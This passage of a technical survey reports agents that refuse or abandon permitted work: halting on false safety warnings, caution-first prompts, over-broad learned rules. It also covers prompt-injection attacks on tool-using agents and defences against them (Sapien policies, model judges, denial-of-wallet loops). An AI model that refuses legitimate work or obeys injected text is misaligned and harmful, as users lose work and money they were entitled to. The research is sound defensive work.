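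The equation is also weaker than correctness, because an agent that rejected every paper would satisfy it. It does not cover a changed verdict in a feedback file either, because that change affects the answer a careful reader would reach from the files.

### What Biba's model would demand

Computer scientists studied data integrity long before language-model agents existed. Kenneth Biba wrote an early and influential account, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), for a US Air Force project. It defines integrity as keeping to a well-defined code of behavior and uses "sabotage" for improper modifications that make a system depart from that code. The threats it lists include false data supplied by another part of the system.

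Biba's approach gives each program and file an integrity level and restricts how data moves between levels. Suppose that the user's request has a high level and the feedback files have a low one, because outsiders can alter them. The user wants a summary reliable enough for a hiring decision, so the summary file has a high level. Biba's three main policies would treat the agent differently:

- **Strict integrity:** a program may read only files at or above its own level and write only files at or below it. A high-level agent could not read the feedback, and a low-level agent could not write the summary.
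- **Low-water mark:** a program may read anything, but its level falls to the lowest level it has read. The agent would lose the right to write the summary as soon as it opened a feedback file.
- **Ring:** a program may read anything and keeps its level. The agent could do the task, but only its own judgement would keep false content out of the summary.

The first two policies guarantee protection against contamination from the feedback, but they prevent the agent from doing the task as the user intended. The user could give the summary file a low level, and the agent could then write it. That label would correctly mark the summary as no more trustworthy than the feedback, but somebody would have to check the summary before using it to hire anyone.

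Restricting what an agent reads does not make its work correct. Lecture notes from Purdue University's *Access Control* course point out that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading any. The lecturer concludes that integrity requires some trust in the program itself. The MITRE report assumes that somebody has already established that the program behaves properly, and aims to protect it from later corruption. Nobody can currently establish that a language model that summarizes arbitrary text will behave properly on every input.

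### What Clark and Wilson's model would demand

David Clark and David Wilson published a different model in 1987, based on commercial practice. Businesses have long dealt with employees who misuse access that they need for their jobs. The model's central requirement, as quoted in a later lecture from Purdue University's *Access Control* course, is that no user, "even if authorized", may change data in ways that damage the company's assets or records. The problem of attacks within permissions is similar, with an agent in place of the employee.

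In *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) sum up the integrity policy as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. Each would impose a requirement on how the agent works.

A well-formed transaction changes important data only through an approved procedure that keeps the records valid. The agent would lose its general permission to write text into the summary file and might instead call a procedure that records one verdict per candidate, accepts only certain values and checks them against the feedback. Clark and Wilson's rules require a procedure that takes in outside data to turn any input into valid data or reject it. People can test a short piece of code against that standard but can't certify a language model in the same way, so the model should use the procedure, not replace it.

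Separation of duties means no single person can carry out a whole process that would hide a fraud. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the example of an employee who enters new stock into the system and may not also check stock out. For the interview task, someone other than the agent would have to approve the summary. A second agent that read the same feedback files would be a weaker check than a person who knew the candidates, since one injection might mislead both agents. The audit trail would record what the agent read and wrote, so an investigator could find the source of an error and restore the earlier version.

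Clark and Wilson's model suits agents better than Biba's strict policy because it lets them work with unreliable material and relies on procedures and independent checks for protection. However, it takes more human time and depends on the checker actually looking. It also cannot make anyone do the work, because an agent that reads the feedback and stops has falsified no records.

The model also requires a company to confirm that its records match the real world, which no check inside the computer can do. Somebody therefore counts the stock in the warehouse from time to time and compares the result with the database. For the interview summary, the equivalent would be asking the interviewers what they recommended.

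## How much a tighter policy blocks

No permission check can guarantee that an agent finishes its work or does it correctly, but a tight policy leaves a hijacked agent fewer ways to do harm. Tiffany and colleagues measured this by comparing their policy engine, Sapien, with plain allowlists on the same tasks.

### How Sapien builds and enforces a policy

A Sapien policy describes whole sequences of tool calls. Its notation comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns. A full stop means "then", a plus sign means "or" and an asterisk means "any number of times". A double bar lets two subtasks interleave while each keeps its own order. In this notation, a policy for the interview task could look like this:

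```
(read_file(path=PREDICATE(in_feedback_folder))@notes)*
  . write_file(path="interview_summary.md", text=PREDICATE(is_faithful))
```

The agent may read any number of files in the feedback folder and then write the summary once. The label @notes saves the arguments and result of each read so later rules can refer to them. PREDICATE marks a test on an argument. The test is a short Python function that the policy model writes along with the policy. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoice list before paying, fixes the vendor as Acme, and checks the amount against the list.

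For some requests, the tasks become known only during the run. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the initial policy allows only the call that fetches the page and leaves a hole after it. When the page arrives, the policy model writes rules for the tasks listed there, and Sapien puts those rules in the hole. Without the hole, the policy would have to allow every tool after the fetch. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, as if its text were part of the request. But anyone who can edit the page can then choose the tasks.

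A test can also use a language model to answer a yes/no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. This judge receives only the texts it must compare, which gives an injection fewer ways to reach it. Its answer can only remove permissions, so if an attacker gets the judge to approve a bad summary, the agent can still send that summary only to the address the other rules specify.

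Sapien enforces the policy by compiling it into a state machine that tracks every position the run could have reached. Suppose the user wants an Acme invoice forwarded and a question from Bob answered. Both subtasks begin with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so a search could belong to either. Sapien keeps both readings until the agent tries to forward a message, then drops any reading in which that message is not an Acme invoice. If no reading permits a call, Sapien refuses it and returns the code of the test that failed.

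### A test that assumes a hijacked agent

AgentDojo's usual score depends partly on how well the model resists injection, so Tiffany and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on that resistance. For each pair of a user task and an attacker goal, they checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the goal.

They trusted the model that wrote the initial policy, and any rules it added later from data the attacker could not touch. Otherwise they assumed the worst: every judge answers yes, and a hole filled from the attacker's text allows every tool. They then settled each case as follows:

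1. If the policy ruled out a tool that the goal required, they counted the attack as blocked.
2. If the policy allowed the sample attack that comes with AgentDojo, they counted the case as open.
3. A model received the policy and the goal and searched for a permitted route. If it found one, the case was open.
4. The researchers decided any remaining cases by hand.

They used a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of tasks and goals, up from 629 in the original. They also used Toolathlon, a suite of 108 tasks that often take dozens of steps. Its tasks draw on 32 applications, including GitHub and Google Workspace, with more than 600 tools between them. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote one or two for each task, 212 in all. For comparison, a model also wrote an allowlist for each task from the user's request. The results with Gemini 3.8 Flash were:

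| | AgentDojo (949 cases) | Toolathlon (212 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the allowlist | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| Blocked by Sapien | 93.4% | 64.6% |
| Left open by the allowlist | About 129 | About 143 |
| Left open by Sapien | About 63 | About 75 |

Toolathlon looks much harder because the researchers chose attacker goals that target the tools and data of the user's own task. Many AgentDojo goals instead need a tool unrelated to the task, such as a payment tool during an inbox summary, and an allowlist is enough to block those. In one Toolathlon case, the user wants a walking route across campus saved to a file, and the attacker wants the route to lead a student through dangerous construction zones.

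In both suites, Sapien blocked about half of the cases that the allowlist let through. The gap between 93.4% and 64.6% therefore mostly reflects how many attacks were easy to block. The Toolathlon figure also depends on which goals the researchers wrote. If they had written only goals that put false content in the right file, Sapien would have blocked almost none, because they assumed that the judges always fail.

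The quality of the policies varied with the model that wrote them. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked between 93.2% and 95.2% of attacks, depending on which of four models wrote the policies. On a sample of 40 Toolathlon cases, the share blocked ranged from 62.5% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 85.0% with Claude Opus 5. Both models used the same policy language, so the better result came from tighter policies, but the difference is only nine cases in a small sample and gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

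For the goals tested, these figures are a worst case, since a real attacker must also persuade the model, which can be hard or easy. Shi and colleagues found that AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, carefully crafted injections succeeded 90.55% of the time, averaged over four models in one of the paper's two agent designs.

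### What got through

Of the attacks that remained possible, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon were semantic, which means a rule could block them only by judging the meaning of a text. The harm was usually in something the agent wrote, such as a file, a message or its final reply. In the other semantic cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a document that the attacker controlled, so the gap in the policy allowed any action.

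The AgentDojo percentages seem to combine all four models, because they fit the roughly 223 cases left open across the four but not the 63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On that reading, about 183 of the 223 were semantic. About 80 of the 223 (36%) come from a single goal that only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, so no policy on tool calls could have closed them.

Imprecise policies explain 1.8% of the open cases on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon (about 12 of 75), and Sapien's language could have made these policies tighter. The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo came from letting the agent read without restriction.

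These shares limit what better policy writing can achieve. If the policy model had made no avoidable mistakes on Toolathlon, about 63 cases would still have been open, and Sapien would have blocked about 70% of the attacks instead of 64.6%.

### What strict policies cost

Sapien's policies rarely stopped the agent from finishing its task. On AgentDojo, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, depending on the model. On 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, 43 of 80 runs succeeded with Sapien and 45 without it.

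The failures show how hard it is to write exact rules before seeing the data. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". In another case, a judge blocked the agent from updating a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment. Other policies left out a reading tool that the task needed.

A looser policy language does not always prevent such failures. Because an allowlist cannot limit a tool's arguments, the model that writes it tends to withhold sensitive tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed list of jobs. The allowlist excluded sending mail because of the risk of leaks, but one of the jobs was to send a reply, so the task failed. Sapien waited for the list and then allowed mail only to the list's sender.

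The larger drawback was delay. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with an allowlist and 548 with no policy. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, but the policy also guided the agent, which needed about 20% fewer steps on tasks it completed both with and without Sapien. There was no such reduction on short tasks. On AgentDojo, the average task took between 66 and 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and between 12 and 62 seconds without a policy.

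Other strict policies have reduced task completion far more. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared two such policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. One blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The other traces where each argument came from, and allows an action if the user asked for that kind of action and its target comes from a trusted source. In all the runs compared here, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

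With the reminder alone, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Tracing arguments reduced these figures to 62.5% and 0.9%, while blocking by context reduced them to 33.2% and 0.6%. The stricter policy lowered task completion by another 29 percentage points, but the further drop in successful attacks was no larger than the variation between runs.

### Narrower tools and more exact rules

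Simple rules cannot check what a program will do, so Tiffany and colleagues removed a general Python tool from Toolathlon for every agent they compared, with or without a policy. The removal affected a handful of tasks in which agents might otherwise have used the tool for arbitrary computation.

Coding agents can't easily give up broad tools, because they need to run tests and scripts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) therefore monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or start a process. The agent keeps its command line, and the monitor checks what each command does. The paper's fixed policy lists 60 permissions for resources that most tasks need, such as system programs and shared libraries.

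When everything not on the list was forbidden, the policy blocked all 340 attacks in the tests. But it also reduced the share of coding tasks completed from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly because the agent could no longer write to the repository. The list was the same for every task, so a policy written for each request should let the agent complete more of them.

When the request names the file, using its exact path in the policy is an easier improvement. It would have prevented some of the 12 Toolathlon cases that Tiffany and colleagues attribute to imprecision. But a rule based on a wrong guess blocks legitimate work, as in the London hotel case.

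Rules can also check some choices that depend on data. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the argument-tracing policy of Palumbo and colleagues identifies that file from the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. This works because "largest" has an exact meaning. The policy had no rule for choosing a hotel by price and rating, and in a few runs without the reminder it allowed an injected booking.

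### A model as judge

Joos and Pradel added a language model to decide whether to allow system calls that their fixed list did not cover. For each system call, the model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, and assesses whether the access is necessary and safe. It refuses anything unsafe, however necessary. The less necessary an access seems, the more certain its safety must be for the model to allow it.

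With the judge, the agent completed 72.94% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as with no supervision. Attack success fell from 99.41% to 10.59%. The judge made fewer than eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in a typical task, and the fixed list and a record of earlier decisions handled the rest. The judge added about a third of a cent and 47 seconds to each task, a large delay given that an unsupervised run took only about a minute.

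These results are good evidence that a model can recognize destructive actions, such as deleting a system file or overwriting credentials, but weaker evidence about attacks that use only permitted actions. Most of the attacks that succeeded looked harmless when judged alone. In one type of attack, which succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, the judge could see which file a program would change but not the text it would write. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge that text, which would help it assess the change but would also give attackers another way to get their text to it. Injections in the task description, which the judge already reads, succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for attacks hidden in tools or repositories.

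A judge that checks an interview summary has the different task of comparing two texts, so Tiffany and colleagues' worst-case test doesn't show how often it would catch a false verdict. Using a judge adds only 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task. It is therefore worth adding one where the rules don't cover a case, as long as it isn't the only protection for an important result.

### Asking the user

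In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 39.9% with no defence and 2.5% with a policy that stayed fixed during the run. The rate fell to 1.0% when the policy could change during the run and every new permission was approved automatically. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every request for more permissions.

The reviewer's job was to remove inappropriate permissions, which can stop attacks that need a permission the task does not. To catch a false "strong hire", the reviewer would also have to read the summary and compare it with the feedback, redoing some of the work the user delegated to the agent.

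Tiffany and colleagues chose not to refer refused calls to the user, because that would shift the burden of enforcement onto a person. They suggest a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions, such as making a large transfer or deleting a repository, even when the request allows them. This seems sensible, because people can give proper attention to a few important decisions but not to every tool call.

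### What counts as a successful attack

A defence can have a low attack success rate because it prevents harm or because the test does not count some kinds of harm. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a monitor that lets outside text suggest an action but requires separate evidence that the user authorized it. The paper defines a violation at step t as

Violationₜ = Execute(cₜ) ∧ ¬Permitted(cₜ),

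which means that the call cₜ runs although the user's request and the legitimate steps so far do not authorize it. An attack succeeds if untrusted text induced such a call and the call had a real external effect.

This definition does not count stopping early or endless rereading, since neither has an unauthorized external effect. A false verdict goes into a file that the user asked the agent to write, so it counts only if the user's authorization extends to the wording. Other recent tests draw the line in different places:

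| Test | What counts as a successful attack | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues | The policy permits some route to the attacker's goal | Any harm that is not among the chosen goals |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Outside text induces a call with an unauthorized external effect | Unfinished work and needless reading |
| Palumbo and colleagues, stricter count | AgentDojo scores a success, unless the monitor blocked every call towards the goal | Time and work lost while the agent pursues blocked calls |
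| Joos and Pradel | The attack takes effect on the machine or reaches the attacker's server | Poor code changes and unnecessary model requests |

Palumbo and colleagues found 10 successes, by their stricter count, in 4,745 attacked runs with the argument-tracing policy and the reminder. In all 10, the agent's final reply recommended the attacker's hotel, which required no tool call. The policy blocked every attack in the test that depended on a tool, but none of those attacks involved false text in a file the user had requested.

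The share of user tasks completed under attack reflects some of the uncounted harm. With SARA and GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, only 0.06% of attacks succeeded, yet the agent failed to complete the user's task in more than a third of the attacked runs. Most of those failures probably had little to do with the attacks, because the agent also failed a third of its tasks without any attack. Under attack on AgentDojo, the agent with SARA also used 1.91 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent.

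The same comparison included a detector that scans tool results for injections. It reduced attack success from 15.79% to 3.94%, but the agent completed only 25.57% of tasks under attack, compared with 56.01% without a defence. Shi and colleagues explain that this kind of detector ends the run when it flags an injection. Ending the run stops an attacker who wants a payment, but it achieves the goal of one who wants to prevent the work.

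AgentDojo and Toolathlon, as Tiffany and colleagues used them, don't measure whether an attacker can stop the work or waste the user's money. If the researchers had added "end the run early" as an attacker goal for every task, the attacker could have achieved it under every policy they tested. The attacker could also have run up a large bill under any policy that let the agent repeat a call without limit.

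## Making an agent stop, refuse or fail

The simplest way to harm a user within an agent's permissions is to stop the agent from finishing its work. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between attacks that make a model useless for all tasks and attacks that block one capability, such as a chatbot's web search. The three techniques they list are slow background tasks, disabled tools, and model output in a form that makes later calls fail or leaves the reply empty. They credit all three to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection.

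Stopping an agent can do more damage than stopping a chatbot, because the agent may leave a job half done. If an agent stops partway through paying ten invoices, somebody has to work out which ones it paid.

### Four kinds of stoppage

In the interview task, stopped work could take four forms:

| Failure | What the user sees | What the log of tool calls shows |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A summary of some candidates, or a message that the work is done but no file | Ordinary calls that end too soon |
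| Refusal | A message that the agent will not continue, usually with a reason | Some reading, then no write |
| Disabled capability | A message that the agent cannot open files, or a summary written without them | No calls to the file-reading tool |
| Unusable output | An empty or garbled file, or a blank reply | A full set of calls, perhaps with errors near the end |

A refusal is the easiest to notice because the agent gives it as its answer. The other three can look like finished work until somebody opens the file.

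None of these logs contains a forbidden call. In the first three, the only evidence is a missing call, which a reviewer can spot only by knowing which calls the task required, such as one read for every file in the feedback folder. To detect unusable output, the reviewer has to look at the output file. The reviewer also can't determine the cause from the log alone, because a software fault or an exhausted budget can end a run in the same way, and some refusals are correct.

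### Why attack success rates miss this harm

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections partly by whether the attacker wants the user's task to succeed. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, an injection could make the agent send it only to the attacker, so the task fails, or to both the attacker and the supervisor, so the task succeeds. An attacker can also aim solely to disrupt the task.

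Most tests give the attacker an aim other than stopping the agent, such as obtaining a payment. If the agent reads the injection and gives up, the test records a successful defence. An agent that abandoned every task at the first step would therefore have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also complete none of its users' tasks. The share of tasks completed under attack reveals this problem.

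Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured both rates in three of AgentDojo's settings. They compared plain-text injections with ones that imitated the format of a model's own conversations. The table gives results for four of their models, in percent:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, basic plain-text attack | Success rate of that attack | Fewest tasks completed under any attack |
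|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 80.7 | 50.9 | 17.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-oss | 66.7 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 77.2 | 71.5 | 5.9 | 35.0 |

Qwen-3 completed between 22.9% and 52.4% of its tasks, depending on the attack. GPT-oss's completion rate fell by 47 percentage points under the basic attack, even though that attack almost never achieved its goal. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to needless tool calls that led to runs ending early.

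As in AgentDojo's original tests, the lost tasks were a side effect of attacks with other aims. The models date from 2025.

Some combined scores hide the harm again. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, use one called net resilient performance:

NRP = BU × (1 − ASR),

where BU is the share of tasks completed without an attack and ASR is the attack success rate. An agent that finished every task in normal conditions and gave up whenever it met an injection would get a perfect score of 1. They also report task completion under attack separately, which would expose such an agent.

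### When caution is the weakness

Developers often tell agents to stop and ask if something looks risky. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this instruction. Each of 51 ordinary tasks had a clean version and a version with a false warning in material from an untrusted source. The official records were the same in both versions and contained no reason to stop. Xiao counted the tasks that the agent completed in the clean version but failed in the other, which excludes tasks the agent could not do anyway.

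An added instruction to put caution first made all three models easier to stop:

| Model | Pairs lost to the warning, usual prompt | Pairs lost, caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so a developer who tested the cautious prompt only on clean tasks would have seen no drop in the completion rate.

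Telling the agent to check a warning before obeying it worked better. On 15 document tasks, Xiao labelled each source by how much the agent should trust it, and told the agent to compare any warning with official records or with the content itself. Gemini 3 Flash then completed all the tasks with false warnings, up from 13% under the caution-first prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 27% to 100% and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 73%. Forging the trust label made little difference in these tasks, because the agents could still check the records.

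The gains were less consistent on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Checking also did not reliably protect secrets. In seven publishing tasks with confidential content, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times with the checking instructions and twice without them. The samples are small, and the experiment supplied trustworthy labels, which a real deployment would have to obtain.

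Strict security instructions can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work when no attacker is present. *CARI* (2026) compared a mild warning with a strict policy for coding agents, and paired each malicious request with a similar legitimate one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strict policy cut attack success from 94.7% to 6.0%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests the agent carried out from 100% to 60.7%. With GPT-5.4-mini, that share fell from 88.7% to 20.7%.

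#### Robots and false alarms

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore warnings can itself be dangerous. The study simulated a home robot whose model received a camera image, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. The model could choose from 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attacker could only add short false safety alerts to the transcript.

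The tests used four models with seven system prompts, one of which had the model trust the audio. With that prompt, the five most effective alerts halted the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. A prompt that told the model to treat all audio as unreliable reduced this to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Every prompt that reduced successful attacks also weakened the models' response to genuine hazards.

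The robot could also lose time without halting. Under the distrustful prompt, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attacked trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the alert instead of continuing its task. A log of emergency stops alone would therefore miss most of the disruption. Some disruption also occurred without an attack, but the attack raised the rate by 31.5 percentage points.

A version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed halted in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original, which suggests that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

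A false alert can have the same wording as a real one, and the model had no sensor readings to check them against. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend verifying the speaker before the text reaches the model and using separate safety hardware, but they did not test either measure. Their results cover the model's decisions in simulation and do not show how a physical robot would behave.

#### Security rules that become too broad

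Some defences learn from attacks, and what they learn can be wrong. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies a system called SED. When SED classifies a run as harmful, a model writes a rule to prevent similar harm, and SED applies the rule to later runs.

In a test of SED, an injection led an agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly identified the harm, but its new rules could treat adding people as dangerous in general, even when the user had asked for it. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before this episode (five tasks, each repeated ten times), but only 18 of 50 afterwards. It still completed every unrelated task. The original kind of injection failed in all 60 further attempts, so the attack success rate alone would not reveal the drop in legitimate requests completed.

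The attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection, since otherwise SED has no harmful run to learn from. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the injections in the test. But SED sometimes misjudged harmless runs, so an over-broad rule can appear without an attacker.

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first showed the rule-writing model a similar legitimate request alongside the attack. The second tested each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests and narrowed it if it was too broad. In a separate batch of runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests after the attack with no remedy, 82% with the first remedy and 88% with the second. With a different agent model, the first remedy raised the figure from 44% to 72%, and the second raised it to 60%. Neither remedy restored normal service, partly because agents sometimes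 refused legitimate requests even when the rule allowed them.

### Aborting when an injection is detected

Defences that end an agent's run when they detect an injection prevent the injected action, but they can let the attacker stop the agent instead. More sensitive detection doesn't solve this, because each additional detection ends another run.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025. None protected availability, and eight rejected the whole run when they found an injection. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, an agent protected by Progent took about a fifth less time than an unprotected one, which they attribute to early refusals. The protected agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even without an attack. The tasks required the agent to act on information it found while working,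 which is difficult for policies based mainly on the user's request.

Whether aborting is sensible depends on what is at stake. Let H be the harm of the injected action and q the chance that the agent would carry it out if the run continued. Let L be the loss if the user's task is not done and u the chance that it would fail anyway. Continuing has an expected cost of qH + uL, while aborting costs L. Aborting is therefore better when

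qH > (1 − u)L.

If continuing a task worth 100 dollars carries a 1% chance of a fraudulent payment of 20,000 dollars, the expected loss is 200 dollars and the agent should abort. For the interview summary, where the agent can only read feedback and write one file, the injected action may do little more harm than having no summary. A detector usually reports only that some text looks like an injection, and a rule that aborts on every such report treats both cases the same.

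### Alternatives to aborting

**Dropping the suspect text** lets an agent continue its task. *PromptLocate* (2025) finds the injected part of a text, removes it and lets the model finish with the rest. In a spam-detection task, the model scored 0.89 on clean text, 0.45 under attack and 0.76 after removal. In hate-speech detection, the scores were 0.55, 0.29 and 0.49. These are short text tasks, but an agent's mistakes can build up over many steps.

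SPILLWAY applies a similar idea to agents. Lim and colleagues argue that blocking the bad action is not enough, because a model that has read an injection may keep pursuing the attacker's task and ignore the user's. Their system removes text that resembles instructions before the model reads it. It also checks where each action would send something. If it refuses a call, the agent can try again with details from the user's request. Of the defences they compared, it had the highest average task completion under attack across 12 combinations of model and AgentDojo setting. But some of its removal rules match the benchmark's standard injection format, so this result may overstate how well it finds unfamiliar injections.

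Chang and colleagues found that when detectors discarded a whole tool result because of one suspicious passage, the agent could not continue. Removing only the passage saves more of the evidence, but *SecInfer* (2025) notes that no defence can save the task if the attack removes data the task needs. If the agent has to leave out an interviewer's whole file, it should at least mention the omission in its summary.

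**Restarting from before the injection** helps when hostile text is already in the agent's history. *ElephantAgent* (2026) saves the agent's state at each step. In ten attacked sessions, a model reviewing the record correctly identified the step where the injection entered, and the system restored the state from just before it. The model raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. The recovery command took a median of 1.8 seconds.

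This is good evidence that clean recovery is possible, but all ten trials used the same attack scenario. Recovery also discards any useful work the agent did after the restored step and, like a watchdog's restart, leaves the hostile source in place unless somebody removes it.

**Passing the decision to a person** has the least evidence behind it. In the design of *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a separate model examines what a web agent is viewing before each action. If it raises an alert, the task ends unless a person authorizes the action, so the task also ends when nobody is available. An attacker who can cause many alerts may also teach people to ignore them, as Steinberg and Gal warn about false alarms from robots. Wang and colleagues list users' willingness and ability to step in as an open problem.

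An agent could reasonably continue harmless steps without the suspect text, while keeping the separate confirmation step that Tiffany and colleagues suggest for high-stakes actions.

### Can the user just try again?

A stopped task is often only a nuisance, because the user can run it again. This is especially true if the failure was accidental and the agent has only read files, which leaves nothing to clean up.

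But the user has to know that the task failed. A refusal makes that clear, while a summary that leaves out two candidates may not. The delay itself can also cause damage, for example if the agent was supposed to file a document by a deadline.

A retry may also fail if the agent reads the hostile text again or if the first attempt left traces in its state or memory. In the *ElephantAgent* tests, the injected text stayed in the unprotected agent's state in all ten trials. SED's over-broad rule also stayed in the agent's memory. Ordinary use weakened the rule's effect, but the agent still completed only about 60 to 65% of the legitimate requests the rule affected.

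Continuing in the same conversation may make further halts more likely. When Steinberg and Gal ran four-turn conversations with repeated false alerts, Qwen3-VL halted on 87.0% of the attacked turns under the trusting prompt, compared with 28.2% in tests of single decisions. They suggest that the model's earlier reasoning about safety made it more inclined to stop again.

A retry is therefore most likely to work if the user starts a fresh session, leaves out the suspect source and reviews any rules the agent has newly learned. To identify the source, the user needs to know what the agent was reading when it stopped, so a harness that ends a run should report this along with the failure.

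## Loops and runaway cost

An attacker can also harm the user by keeping the agent busy. The policy may allow every call and the agent may even finish the task, but the bill is far larger than it should be. Running up a victim's metered bill is called denial of wallet. Earlier researchers defined it for serverless computing, where customers pay each time a program runs. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that call tools.

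In 2023, the security blogger wunderwuzzi23 showed in *LLM Apps* that a prompt injection could make ChatGPT call a plugin over and over. This did users little harm, because ChatGPT seemed to stop after ten calls in one turn, users could press a button to stop it sooner, and they paid a flat subscription, so OpenAI bore the cost. An agent that runs unattended on a metered account has none of these protections unless someone adds them, and wunderwuzzi23 warned that an automated back-end service that read untrusted data could quickly become expensive.

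### Why earlier results keep costing money

Each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so the provider counts every earlier tool result as input again. If a tool result arrives after the first of 20 model calls, the user pays for it 19 times. Some providers store the conversation so that the harness doesn't have to resend it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that old results can still count towards the input of later calls.

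Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, T the number in each tool result and N the number of model calls. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, and call i reads P + (i − 1)T. Over N calls, the total input is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

Suppose the starting prompt has 2,000 tokens and each result has 1,000:

| Model calls | Tokens from the starting prompt | Tokens from earlier results | Total input |
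|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 190,000 | 230,000 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 780,000 | 860,000 |

Doubling the number of calls multiplies token use by 3.7. If the harness sent only the latest result with each prompt, 40 calls would use 119,000 tokens.

The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also joins the history. It also assumes that nothing leaves the history, but harnesses such as Codex shorten it once it gets long. From then on, prompt size is capped, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

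Many providers also discount text they have recently processed, known as cached text. Zhang and colleagues list Mistral Small 4 at 15 cents per million new input tokens and 1.5 cents per million cached tokens. At those prices, the input for the 40 calls would cost about 13 cents without a discount and less than 2 cents if every repeated token qualified. In tests of 20 sessions each, caching halved the cost on Mistral but reduced it by only 0.9% on Groq, where 2% of the input qualified. Because savings vary so much by provider, a spending limit should not rely on the discount.

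### What the attacks cost in tests

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the text returned by a tool the agent was already allowed to call. The researchers ran 243 sessions on six model families, including some ordinary sessions for comparison. In the session with the largest increase, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first model call.

The sums of money were more modest. In a slightly larger set of sessions, 78 used models with a list price:

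| | Attacked sessions (69) | Ordinary sessions (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $0.715 | $0.014 |
| Highest cost | $3.40 | $0.025 |
| Sessions above $0.10 | 51 | 0 |

The median attacked session cost 72 cents, about 50 times as much as the median ordinary one. That is a minor expense for one user, but a company whose agent handled 1,000 such sessions a day would pay about $715 a day instead of $14. These figures ignore cache discounts, and the comparison uses only nine ordinary sessions.

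Sessions with more steps generally had higher ratios of total input to first input. The models sometimes ended an attacked session early. With Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns, and the median ratio was slightly below that of ordinary sessions. But results varied widely between runs of the same attack on the same model, so an operator cannot rely on the model to end the session early. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, are now old.

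### Why the largest ratios are not comparable

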